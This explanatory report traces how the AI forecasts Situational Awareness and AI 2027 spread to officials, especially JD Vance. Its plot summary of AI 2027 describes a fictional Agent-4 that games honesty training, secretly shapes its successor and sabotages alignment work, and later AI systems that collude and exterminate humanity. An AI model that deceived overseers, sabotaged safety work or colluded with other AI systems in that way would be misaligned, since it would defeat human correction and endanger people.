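# How AI scenarios and long essays reach political leaders: Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and their influence

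## What are Situational Awareness and AI 2027?

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are two long forecasts of the near future of artificial intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), published *Situational Awareness* online as a series of essays in June 2024. A small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story told mostly month by month, on 3 April 2025. Both argue that AI may surpass people at every kind of intellectual work within a few years, and that governments are not ready for it. Both found readers in high office, although neither came from a ministry, a university or an established think tank. US Vice President JD Vance, for example, has said that he read *AI 2027*. The two differ a good deal in how much of the text is story, which matters for judging how storytelling affected their reach.

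### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner was about 22 when he wrote Situational Awareness. According to Fortune, he entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which looked for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says he only showed a brainstorming document to three outside researchers, and was really fired over a memo that called the company's security egregiously insufficient. OpenAI denies that his security complaints led to the dismissal. Two months after he was fired, he published the essays and launched a hedge fund that invests on the same thesis,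 which gave him a financial interest in the forecast.

*Situational Awareness* is 165 pages long. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called it a useful synthesis of Silicon Valley conversations but warned of "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used for leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly threefold), and algorithms become more efficient at about the same rate. Together, the two trends give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. Aschenbrenner then adds "unhobbling", changes that let a model make better use of the ability it has, such as turning a chatbot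 into an agent that carries out tasks independently. He compares OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. He argues that another jump of that size by 2027 would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of intellectual work a person can, though definitions vary in the exact threshold. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", a weaker claim than a prediction.

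Much of the argument depends on this first step. The comparison with schoolchildren links trends in what goes into the models to a conclusion about what they can do. A reader can accept every number and still doubt that the next ten-thousandfold gain will bring the next stage of schooling.

If AI reaches AGI, it could do AI research, and companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Aschenbrenner thinks these copies might squeeze a decade of algorithmic progress (five orders of magnitude or more) into a year or less. Researchers call it an intelligence explosion when AI progress accelerates because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The explosion would end in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task.

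Situational Awareness argues that the build-out of chips and power stations would cost trillions of dollars and raise American electricity production by tens of percent. It says the leading laboratories treat security as an afterthought and are in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. It also warns that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. Such systems could be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. The worst result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop them. Aschenbrenner considers the technical problem solvable, but he expects a rapid intelligence explosion to make it very tense, and he writes that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Superintelligence would also give whoever holds it a decisive economic and military advantage, so he sees the race with China as a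 matter of the free world's survival. He argues that no startup can handle all this, so by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running some form of AGI project, which he calls "The Project".

Fortune compares Aschenbrenner's aim in Situational Awareness to that of the "Long Telegram", the diplomat George Kennan's warning to Washington about the Soviet Union. It also quotes an AI governance expert who considered the ideas common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and thought Aschenbrenner had packaged them unusually well. If that is right, officials who read him were getting a readable account of what insiders already believed, with little new evidence.

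### The plot of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has five authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025 OpenBrain and its competitors sell AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks for users but often bungle them. OpenBrain concentrates on agents that write code and help with AI research, because a company that automates its own research will advance faster than its competitors. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress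 50% faster. China, which is short of advanced chips, begins in mid-2026 to nationalise its AI research and gather its computing power at a nuclear plant.

AI 2027 uses a series of model releases to depict an intelligence explosion like the one Aschenbrenner describes. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of progress, and OpenBrain keeps the model from the public. In February, China steals its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The President authorises cyberattacks in return, which do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. AI 2027 equates these with 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed, but because of bottlenecks, algorithmic progress is only four times faster. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies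 of Agent-4 and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

AI 2027 explains in some detail why Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewards success at tasks. A small part rewards honesty, but trainers can check honesty only in a narrow domain, and elsewhere an answer that only looks honest scores as well as an honest one. Agent-4 therefore emerges from training driven to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats OpenBrain's written rules as an annoyance, though AI 2027 notes that this description risks anthropomorphising the system. It begins designing its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Copies of Agent-4 then do better on some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs them, which suggests that the undisturbed system had been spending effort on subtle sabotage.

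Safety researchers set out the evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House and OpenBrain form a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide on circumstantial evidence whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The story forks at this decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and officials come to depend on Agent-5 for advice. AI 2027 marks December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Nobody in the story notices this at the time, and the economy is booming. Over 2028, both countries let AI direct a vast build-up of robots and weapons. In 2029, the American and Chinese systems broker a peace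 under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both, but both systems are misaligned and the real bargain is between them. In mid-2030, the successor kills almost all the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in its way.

In the "slowdown" ending, two votes change, so the result is 6–4 the other way and humanity survives. OpenBrain cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, questions them separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the system down. It then works with outside researchers to build models that reason in readable English, while the President uses emergency powers to move rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Even in this hopeful version, humanity's fate depends on the committee of ten to twenty company leaders and government officials who control it. According to the AI Futures Project's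 summary, they use their power in a way "largely good for the world", and the United States buys off China's misaligned AI with resources in deep space.

### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario before. In *What 2026 looks like*, published in August 2021, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of the coming five years. He wrote 2022 first, then wrote 2023 as if his version of 2022 had happened, and so on. He observed that most stories start from an ending and work backwards, whereas reality "isn't trying to entertain anyone or prove a point". Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the post holds up well. They credit it with foreseeing, more than a year before ChatGPT, US controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in written steps. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025) also lists misses: AI first beat humans at the negotiation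 game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025, and a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda failed to appear. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, which became *AI 2027*.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says work on *AI 2027* began in early 2024, when he wrote a first draft with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean worked part-time on chips and security. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the development of AGI. The exercise begins at April 2027 in the story because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The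 misaligned Agent-4, the leaked memo, the vote and both endings come later.

The website surrounds the story with numbers. A side panel gives estimates for each date, notes give reasons, and five supplements set out forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of the run from automated coding to superintelligence, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security. It would be natural to assume that the team worked out these forecasts and then wrote a story to match. Lifland's account is messier. The computing figures did come early and went more or less straight into the text, as did the leading guess about the AI's goals. The forecasts of timelines and speed came later, by which time moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. They shaped the spacing between some milestones, but mainly they explain the team's reasoning after the fact. (The year 2027 was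 the team's single most likely one at publication, and their median years were somewhat later.)

The plot of AI 2027 is also not just a series of the most likely events. Lifland points out that if something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event ends up with a world in which nothing wild ever happens. The team tried to correct for this, but he suspects they did not go far enough. Other details are included because a story needs them. In a note on OpenBrain's contract with the Pentagon, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they have little confidence in the arrangement and chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness".

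The hopeful ending is the one large exception to the forward-only method. After finishing the race ending, the team started from roughly the same point and aimed for a good outcome. According to AXRP's interview, they tried for some time to write a version in which humanity could take as long as it needed to solve alignment, but they could not make the geopolitics realistic. The published branch relies on a delay of a few months and a good deal of luck. The team says it is not a recommendation (the group has since published a further project, *AI 2040*), and Lifland adds that they feared a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

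Alexander volunteered part-time on AI 2027 from October 2024. Lifland says Alexander spent much less time on the project than anyone else but was probably "a very large contributor to the success", because he rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to be a lot more engaging. The team jokes that Alexander wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. Plainer drafts contained much the same forecast, but only the engaging version was published, so there is no way to tell whether the vivid writing made the forecast more persuasive.

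### Essay, scenario and dry report

An argued essay gives reasons for a conclusion. A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, offered as its authors' best guess. A dry report also makes an argument, using evidence, estimates and recommendations, but it tells no story and usually has little personal voice.

*Situational Awareness* is an essay with some narrative in it. It opens in San Francisco, where it describes a few hundred people who can see what is coming and may one day rank with Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, the physicists of the atomic bomb. It looks ahead to an endgame in a secure government room. These passages let the reader in on a secret and surely keep people reading, but the case for AGI by 2027 doesn't depend on them. Without its story, *AI 2027* would be only its supplements, which are close to dry reports.

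The two documents therefore differ as tests of whether storytelling influences officials. If an official changed course after reading Aschenbrenner, the cause could be the trendlines, the China argument, the confident tone or his time at OpenAI, and the narrative would be a much less likely cause. *AI 2027* is the better test, but its readers may also be swayed by a former OpenAI researcher's name, dozens of notes and forecasts that look like serious research even to people who don't open them. The texts are not independent either. An official who read both would have met much the same thesis twice, and *AI 2027* links to Aschenbrenner's essay on laboratory security in its January 2027 chapter, where only OpenBrain insiders and Chinese spies know about Agent-2.

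AI 2027 is written as a story partly because writing one helps its authors think. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that most serious discussion of the future stays abstract, and that writing out a concrete case sometimes shows a possibility to be more or less plausible than one thought. AI 2027 repeats this point in 2025 and adds that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. It calls the task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war, but still worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Before publication, the AI Futures Project had conceded that any forecast so specific "will inevitably be inaccurate".

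The team also chose the scenario format partly for its effect on readers. At the launch, Alexander hoped that the scenario would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least push critics to say specifically where they disagreed. Lifland told AXRP that people are more likely to finish reading a scenario, and that the danger feels "more pressing or real" than in an abstract argument. These reasons are in slight tension with the front page, where the team gives predictive accuracy as its goal and disclaims any exhortation. A forecast written this way can still be honest, but accuracy and engagement are separate aims, and the team brought in a separate writer to make the scenario engaging. Lifland believes that the format worked and that many people read the scenario and were affected by it, though this is an author's impression of his own readers.

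## How did the documents spread from the web to government offices?

Both documents started as free websites with no publisher, and both launched on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, whose long interviews have a following among AI researchers and investors. Patel spoke to Aschenbrenner about *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and to Kokotajlo and Alexander about *AI 2027* in April 2025. Audience figures for *Situational Awareness* are scarce, but several well-connected people recommended it. The figures for *AI 2027* run into the millions, but almost all come from its authors or from people who share their worries.

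Figures like these measure mass attention and are a poor guide to who in government read the documents. An official may instead come across a text through elite relay, where a few trusted people pass it on, or through a direct briefing from the author. Relay and briefings seldom produce figures, but they may have mattered more than mass attention.

### Situational Awareness: investors, a newsletter and Ivanka Trump

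Aschenbrenner released the essays on 4 June 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had already previewed some of their themes in a talk at a company meeting. A four-hour interview with Patel accompanied the release. Aschenbrenner gave his side of the firing and appealed to investors, saying that if markets priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". Listeners could pick up the thesis, and a reason to act on it, without reading the 165 pages. Patel in effect vouched for his guest by giving him that much time. Fortune gives no audience figures for the interview or the essays.

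Tech founders and investors then shared the essay with great urgency, according to Fortune. Fortune doesn't name them, but Aschenbrenner already knew some influential people in that world. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reportedly met him at a dinner in 2021, and the investor Nat Friedman reportedly got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. Both helped to seed his hedge fund. AI safety researchers, usually the first readers of such essays, were more divided. Some agreed with most of the predictions and were glad to see them reach more people, while others thought he had turned their case for caution into a sales pitch. The essay therefore didn't depend on the safety community to spread, and many of the people who shared it were used to investing based on confident predictions about the future.

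On Sunday 23 June, Axios (2024) made the essay the lead item of its morning newsletter. The whole issue was 1,383 words long, which Axios estimated would take five minutes to read, and the item reduced Aschenbrenner's 50,000 words to ten points. They included the trendlines, the forecast for 2027, the prospect of the first $10 trillion company and the warning that American laboratories would soon leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party. None of the ten mentions loss of control. In the summary on its website, Axios also noted that Aschenbrenner invests in AI and that most experts did not expect today's language models to develop into AGI. An official who read only that summary would have had more doubt about the timing than the essay encourages, and would not have learned that Aschenbrenner was worried about control.

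Rebuttals also helped the essay spread. On 2 August, the national security law site Lawfare published *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), which criticizes the assumptions behind AGI by 2027. Such a critique does little for an author's credibility, but lawyers and security specialists learn from it that they are expected to have a view on the essay.

On 25 September 2024, about six weeks before the presidential election, Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* on X. (The post's ID number encodes the date.) *Panda vs. Eagle*, a newsletter essay from the same week, also dates her post to that Wednesday and says Aschenbrenner's essay had already taken the "AI policy bubble by storm". The newsletter's writer responded to her post by arguing, against Aschenbrenner, that cooperation with China would serve American interests better than a race.

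Ivanka Trump held no government job at the time and had no expertise in AI forecasting. But she had a familiar name in her father's circle, and perhaps her recommendation signaled to Republicans that a long essay from San Francisco was worth their time. She posted it sixteen weeks after publication, when a news story would normally have been forgotten. This is the clearest case of a prominent person passing on either document, because the person, the date and the act are all on the public record. Her recommendation doesn't establish that her father or anyone on his campaign opened the link. Five days later Aschenbrenner discussed the essay at Stanford with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, though the university had presumably arranged that event before she posted.

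Fortune's profile makes the boldest claim about officials, that policymakers and people in national security circulated the essay like a choice piece of classified intelligence, but attributes it to nobody. The magazine describes its sources, some of them anonymous, as people who know or have worked with Aschenbrenner, along with investors and others in the technology industry. It doesn't mention government officials among them. The claim may well be true, and officials who pass essays around have good reasons not to be named. But the sentence gives no agency, rank or date, and it may reflect what people in the technology industry thought officials were reading. The report that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers is similarly vague. Those discussions would count as direct briefing if anyone had identified the policymakers.

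A better-documented trace comes from people who work between the laboratories and the government. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI as a national security problem. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, call *Situational Awareness* an "influential manifesto" and link to Ivanka Trump's post. They write that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay. During the same research they spoke to dozens of congressional offices. They describe those meetings as a way to find out which policies lawmakers would consider, and do not say that they discussed the essay in them. Still, this is a plausible way for an argument to enter an office that never received the original, because the visitor has read it. (A copy of the Harris report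 now sits on the website of Prince William County, Virginia, so at least one derivative of the essay has reached a local government's files.)

Harris and Harris also suggest why officials might want such an essay. A former researcher at one of the laboratories told them that the government doesn't really know what goes on inside, and that companies try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to it. If that is roughly right, an articulate former insider was offering officials something they could not easily get through their own channels. Officials would also have found it hard to check whether the insider's confidence was justified. The Harrises have a stake in this account, since a firm like theirs exists to fill that gap in the government's knowledge.

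A former OpenAI researcher who did not admire the details of Situational Awareness told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had caught the attention of powerful people with a narrative that suited the mood at the time: America needed to beat China and take AI security seriously. On this account, the essay also spread partly because influential readers were already inclined to agree with it.

### AI 2027: a launch, then a second life on video

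The *AI 2027* team promoted its own credentials as well as its forecast. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander recalled that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after his 2021 scenario, and that the *New York Times* covered his later break with the company. He also told readers that Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by RAND, a think tank with long ties to the US military. Interviewers brought up the team's credentials too. When Luisa Rodriguez introduced Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and is very concerned about AI risk, she mentioned that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. That story can persuade listeners that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

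The first figures came within weeks, when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched the Patel interview. Rodriguez later put the number of visitors at "something like a million", but she was presumably repeating the team's figure, not confirming it independently. The count includes anyone who closed the page after a paragraph, so it shows that the launch got people to look, but not how many read the scenario, which Kokotajlo puts at about 50 pages.

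In those first weeks the authors also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's programme and Lawfare's podcast. Beck and Lawfare reach people whom an AI researcher's blog would not. The authors also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington group that works on science policy.

AI 2027 also encouraged critics to keep writing. It offered to bet against sceptics and publicised the bets. The first two confirmed were with Diego Basch, who doubts that AI will reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, and Jan Kulveit, who doubts that the scenario will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's old one. It also replied to objections at length and linked to people who disagreed. This was a good way to find errors and, intentionally or not, to stay in the conversation after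 the launch.

On 15 May 2025, six weeks after *AI 2027* was published, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat released his interview with Kokotajlo. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) described the scenario in religious terms, which its own website does not do, and spoke of a "machine god" that might arrive by 2027. He asked how growth would continue if people lost their jobs, why the US and China would keep racing, and where an AI could acquire goals that nobody gave it. He objected that land, permits and supply chains would slow the robot factories down, and would have bet on five to ten years where the scenario has about one. Kokotajlo said early in the interview that his own guess had moved to 2028, and later that the scenario was a forecast and not a recommendation. A careful listener therefore heard more of the scenario's caveats than someone who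 read only the headline, which contained the phrase "Total A.I. Domination".

By his own account, Douthat read the scenario quickly when it came out and spent about two hours thinking dark thoughts. He then set it aside because his job required him to care about tariffs and the new pope, and his children wanted things from him. Officials' jobs also require them to attend to other things. One columnist's experience proves little, but Douthat was a sympathetic reader who took the scenario seriously, and he still put it down within an afternoon. He later returned to it and introduced its author to his audience.

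The scenario later reached its largest audience, most of whom watched a video instead of reading it. 80,000 Hours filmed the video, a retelling called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, in summer 2025. In a review of its video programme, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time by December. The team had hoped for between 15,000 and 50,000 views. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time, and the organisation promoted it in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people. The makers credit the topic, the cinematic look, the presenter and the story format, which makes people want to know what happens next.

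Those 8.9 million views should be treated with the same caution as the website's visitor count. The average view covered 29% of the video, or a little over nine minutes. Anyone who stayed for the introduction heard that the authors predict human extinction "unless we make different choices". Many will have stopped watching before the committee votes on Agent-4, and will not have learned that the scenario has a second ending. The video explains how training might produce a misaligned system, partly in interviews with the authors, but it has no room for the five supplements or their estimates. One critic, Matt Reardon, complained that it doesn't make an argument.

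80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who watches the video or whether they do anything differently afterwards. It estimates that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading its website, a range too wide to be informative. The feedback it collected includes a remark from someone who interviews important people that *AI 2027* is "the one thing that cut through". This suggests that the scenario reached some of those people, but the remark is secondhand, doesn't identify them and leaves it unclear whether they had seen the video or read the text.

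Other adaptations also did well. The BBC World Service made a video about whether AI might destroy humanity in this way, which 80,000 Hours describes as an outlier success for the BBC. A video by the YouTuber Mithuna drew about eight times her usual audience. Three separate producers beat their own averages or expectations with the same material, which is decent evidence that the scenario itself attracts viewers, apart from what any one presenter or newsletter contributed. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* had gone "mega viral" and that its success encouraged the team to attempt another big scenario, *AI 2040*.

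### Which route reached officials?

JD Vance, the best-known reader of AI 2027, did not find it through the 80,000 Hours video, which includes a clip of him saying that he had already read it. The video may have influenced officials who read the scenario later, or voters who then wrote to those officials, but its 8.9 million views can't show either.

For *AI 2027*, only the first six weeks remain unclear, because mass attention and elite relay happened at the same time and are hard to separate. Almost a million visitors make an author more attractive to a broadcaster, and a broadcaster sends more visitors. Douthat's case slightly favours relay. He says he read the scenario when it first came out, so he hardly needed visitor numbers to know it was popular, and he passed on to his audience partly his own judgement that it deserved an hour of their time. It seems likely that an official would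 give more weight to that judgement than to a view count. But a *New York Times* podcast also reaches a mass audience, and whether it counts as relay or mass attention matters less than the fact that its host had read the scenario and could ask about it.

Direct briefing may be the most effective channel per person reached, but it is the least publicly documented. The AI Futures Project invited people working in AI policy to its tabletop exercise but has not published a list of the officials, if any, who accepted. Aschenbrenner's private conversations are similarly hard to assess. The lack of names could mean that the briefings were important and confidential, or that there were few of them.

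Elite relay is the best available explanation for how *Situational Awareness* spread. The founders and investors, Ivanka Trump and the Harrises all fit it, and the essay had no known mass audience that could explain the spread instead. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from people near power to people in office, which rests on an unattributed sentence in Fortune.

### The essays that vanished

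Both histories involve leaving OpenAI, writing something long and vivid about 2027 and launching it with Patel, but repeating those steps may not be enough to get Washington's attention. Fortune notes that many long, dense essays on AI risk and strategy appear every year and that most vanish after brief debates on forums such as LessWrong, a site popular with people who worry about AI. Even Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI and came to admire *Situational Awareness*, remembers that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one".

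Two successes therefore don't give a success rate without the number of comparable texts. The rate at which they reached high office would be one in ten if 20 appeared in those years, and one in 250 if 500 did. Fortune's "most" is a journalist's impression and doesn't settle which is closer. A fair count would have to include pieces like *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, a rival scenario by a writer called Yitzi in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The *AI 2027* team linked to it with some enthusiasm. The count would also have to include Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which he wrote by the same method before he worked at OpenAI. It impressed Alexander, who doesn't mention any interest from governments.

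That earlier scenario is about the closest available case to a controlled comparison, but much else had changed by 2025. By then Kokotajlo had a track record, a public break with OpenAI, a team, a professional writer and an audience that had used ChatGPT. Any of these could explain the difference, so the comparison is mainly evidence that a dated, step-by-step story is not enough by itself.

Survivorship bias also makes it hard to tell why the documents spread. Both had a former OpenAI researcher as an author, a friendly podcast and a forecast date close enough to be alarming, but nobody can tell how much these features helped without knowing how many forgotten essays shared them. Even the people closest to the process seem to have trouble predicting what will spread. 80,000 Hours underestimated the audience for its own video by a factor of at least 178.

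There is also a bias in the other direction. The two documents are famous partly because prominent people mentioned them in public. If an adviser put a plain memo in a minister's folder and it changed the minister's mind, the memo would have no view count and no post on X, so it would be missing from lists of both influential and failed AI texts.

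## What did JD Vance and other politicians say about them?

One remark by JD Vance is the best evidence that either document reached a senior official. In a *New York Times* interview released on 21 May 2025, 48 days after *AI 2027* appeared, the vice president told Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He named neither the paper nor its author. He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, but it is much harder to say how much of it he read or whether it changed his mind.

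### What Vance told Douthat

The two men spoke in Rome. They had come for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). The chapter list of the New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* shows that they discussed faith, immigration, the courts and trade for more than 48 minutes before turning to AI.

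Douthat began with jobs, saying he wanted to leave existential risk aside and ask how people respond to "a sense of their own obsolescence". Vance answered that technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. He said that forecasters in the 1970s expected cash machines to put hundreds of thousands of bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers now than there were then. Truck drivers, he suggested, might sleep more and spend less of the day staring at a highway.

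*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, an article in the policy newsletter Slow Boring, objected that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. It added that driverless taxis already run in several American cities, so the last mile of a delivery isn't safe from automation either. It also credited Vance with engaging with the subject more than Donald Trump and most Democrats do. Vance's answer also fits badly with *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over the work of OpenBrain's programmers. Readers may find this implausible, but Vance gave his view of jobs without mentioning the scenario.

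Vance was more worried about AI companionship, a danger that *AI 2027* is not about. The Daily Beast's *JD Vance says he and Pope Leo XIV discussed online dating* reports that he thought AI could be "profoundly dark and negative" if lonely teenagers turned to chatbots and ended up more isolated. He thought a chatbot built to give them a dopamine rush would make ordinary people, who have their own wants and needs, seem less satisfying.

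Vance then turned to security, in a passage that the newsletter Faster, Please! quotes. He imagined waking up in a world with no cybersecurity, where a safe bank account is a relic of the past and AI-directed activity in space has made American communications hostile or useless. He said he was worried about "this stuff" and added that he had read the paper but had not listened to the podcast. Douthat replied, "If you read the paper, you got the gist," and moved on to his last question about AI, so Vance did not go on to say what the paper argued.

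Douthat's last question was whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," said Vance. He feared that if the United States paused, China would carry on and Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI. He finished by talking about the Pope, saying he thought the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership through the changes AI would bring.

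It is tempting to read a good deal into the fact that Vance never mentioned misaligned systems or human extinction. But Douthat had steered away from the most extreme outcomes twice, once before the question about jobs and once before the question about a pause, so the silence is partly his doing. The answer about China is the closest Vance came to the plot of *AI 2027*, where the committee votes on Agent-4 with a Chinese rival close behind. Even so, he didn't need the scenario to think of it. Competition with China was already a standard argument in Washington, and Aschenbrenner had built much of *Situational Awareness* on it. (Commentators disagree about whether the answer was a success or a failure for the scenario's authors.)

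### How much did he read?

Vance said he had read a paper, and the evidence strongly suggests it was *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had appeared on Douthat's programme on 15 May, six days before the Vance interview came out, and the listing for his episode describes *AI 2027* as its subject. Douthat didn't need to ask which guest Vance meant. Faster, Please! also identified the paper as *AI 2027* soon after the interview, and no other paper seems to fit.

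Later accounts leave out this step. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) stated that Vance had read *AI 2027*. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* introduced the scenario as one "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". Both are probably right, but they appear to repeat the remark from the interview, so they probably don't count as separate confirmations.

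It seems reasonable to believe that Vance had read something. Politicians have reasons to claim that they have read things, and a guest may want to please his host. But Vance brought the paper up himself, and he also admitted that he had skipped his host's podcast about it, which was unlikely to flatter his host.

The word "read" is harder to interpret. A busy official might use it for the whole scenario (about 50 pages without the supplements), a summary, a few pages an adviser had marked, or a staff memo. These would give him quite different ideas of the document. A summary can include both endings but omit the account of how training produces Agent-4's goals, which is the part that explains why anyone should expect an AI system to turn against its makers. A staff memo would probably stress whatever matters most to the office, such as China and cyberattacks. Vance raised those subjects,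 but a vice president would also be likely to remember them from the full text.

Vance's worries don't match the scenario closely enough to show whether he knew its contents. The cyberattacks in *AI 2027* mainly concern stolen model weights and rival AI projects, not people's bank accounts. He didn't mention the leaked memo, the committee's vote or the fork between two endings, any of which would have shown some knowledge of the scenario, and Douthat didn't test his knowledge.

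A year later, in May 2026, Pope Leo published an encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, on AI. When NBC News asked Vance about it, he said, "What I read of it sounds very profound," as Inquirer's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* reports. So he will sometimes admit to having read only part of a text. He made no such qualification about *AI 2027*, which is slight evidence that he read it more fully. But the cases differ somewhat, since a prominent Catholic can expect follow-up questions about an encyclical and has good reason to be careful.

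### What changed in his views, and what did not

Vance was suspicious of companies that ask for AI regulation before *AI 2027* was published. Before he became vice president, GZERO Media reported his claim that technology companies talk about existential risk to lobby for rules that suit them. He made a similar case against regulation at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine* (Soliman, 2025) summarises the speech's message as American leadership, resistance to regulatory overreach and protection of free expression.

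He still held this view in September 2026, when he called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). In an interview with NBC News soon afterwards, he argued that AI's developers should bear most of the responsibility for its consequences, and that heavy regulation might end up shielding them from it (Vedomosti, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19*, 2026). He had earlier told companies that believe they are building a Frankenstein to stop. *AI 2027* comes from a nonprofit with no AI product to protect, which may be why he could take it seriously while dismissing similar warnings from the industry. But his advice to the companies doesn't address one of the scenario's main points, that a developer with a rival close behind will find it very hard to stop.

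Vance sounds firmer about not slowing AI development than he did in 2025, when Douthat asked him about an emergency and he didn't know whether the government could pause. By September 2026 he was rejecting calls to slow AI development and saying that Americans "should not be scared". Those calls concerned the general pace of development, so he might still give the same answer about an emergency.

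He also became more openly dismissive of the idea of an AI takeover. After a White House meeting with technology executives at the end of September 2026, he complained of "a lot of doomerism" and said that many Americans hear about AI and think of Skynet. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he rejected this fear but warned that the most advanced models already pose serious cybersecurity risks. His worry about cybersecurity had changed little since May 2025. Vedomosti reports that in the NBC interview he compared the alarm over AI to the panic during the COVID pandemic, while accepting that the risks are real.

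Vance does talk about human control of AI. In 2026 he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines". On 1 December, at Samford University in Alabama, he said that superintelligence "will be just fine" as long as people remember that "man must be in control of the robots". The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* quotes him basing this on Genesis, where God gives dominion over the earth to man and not to a machine.

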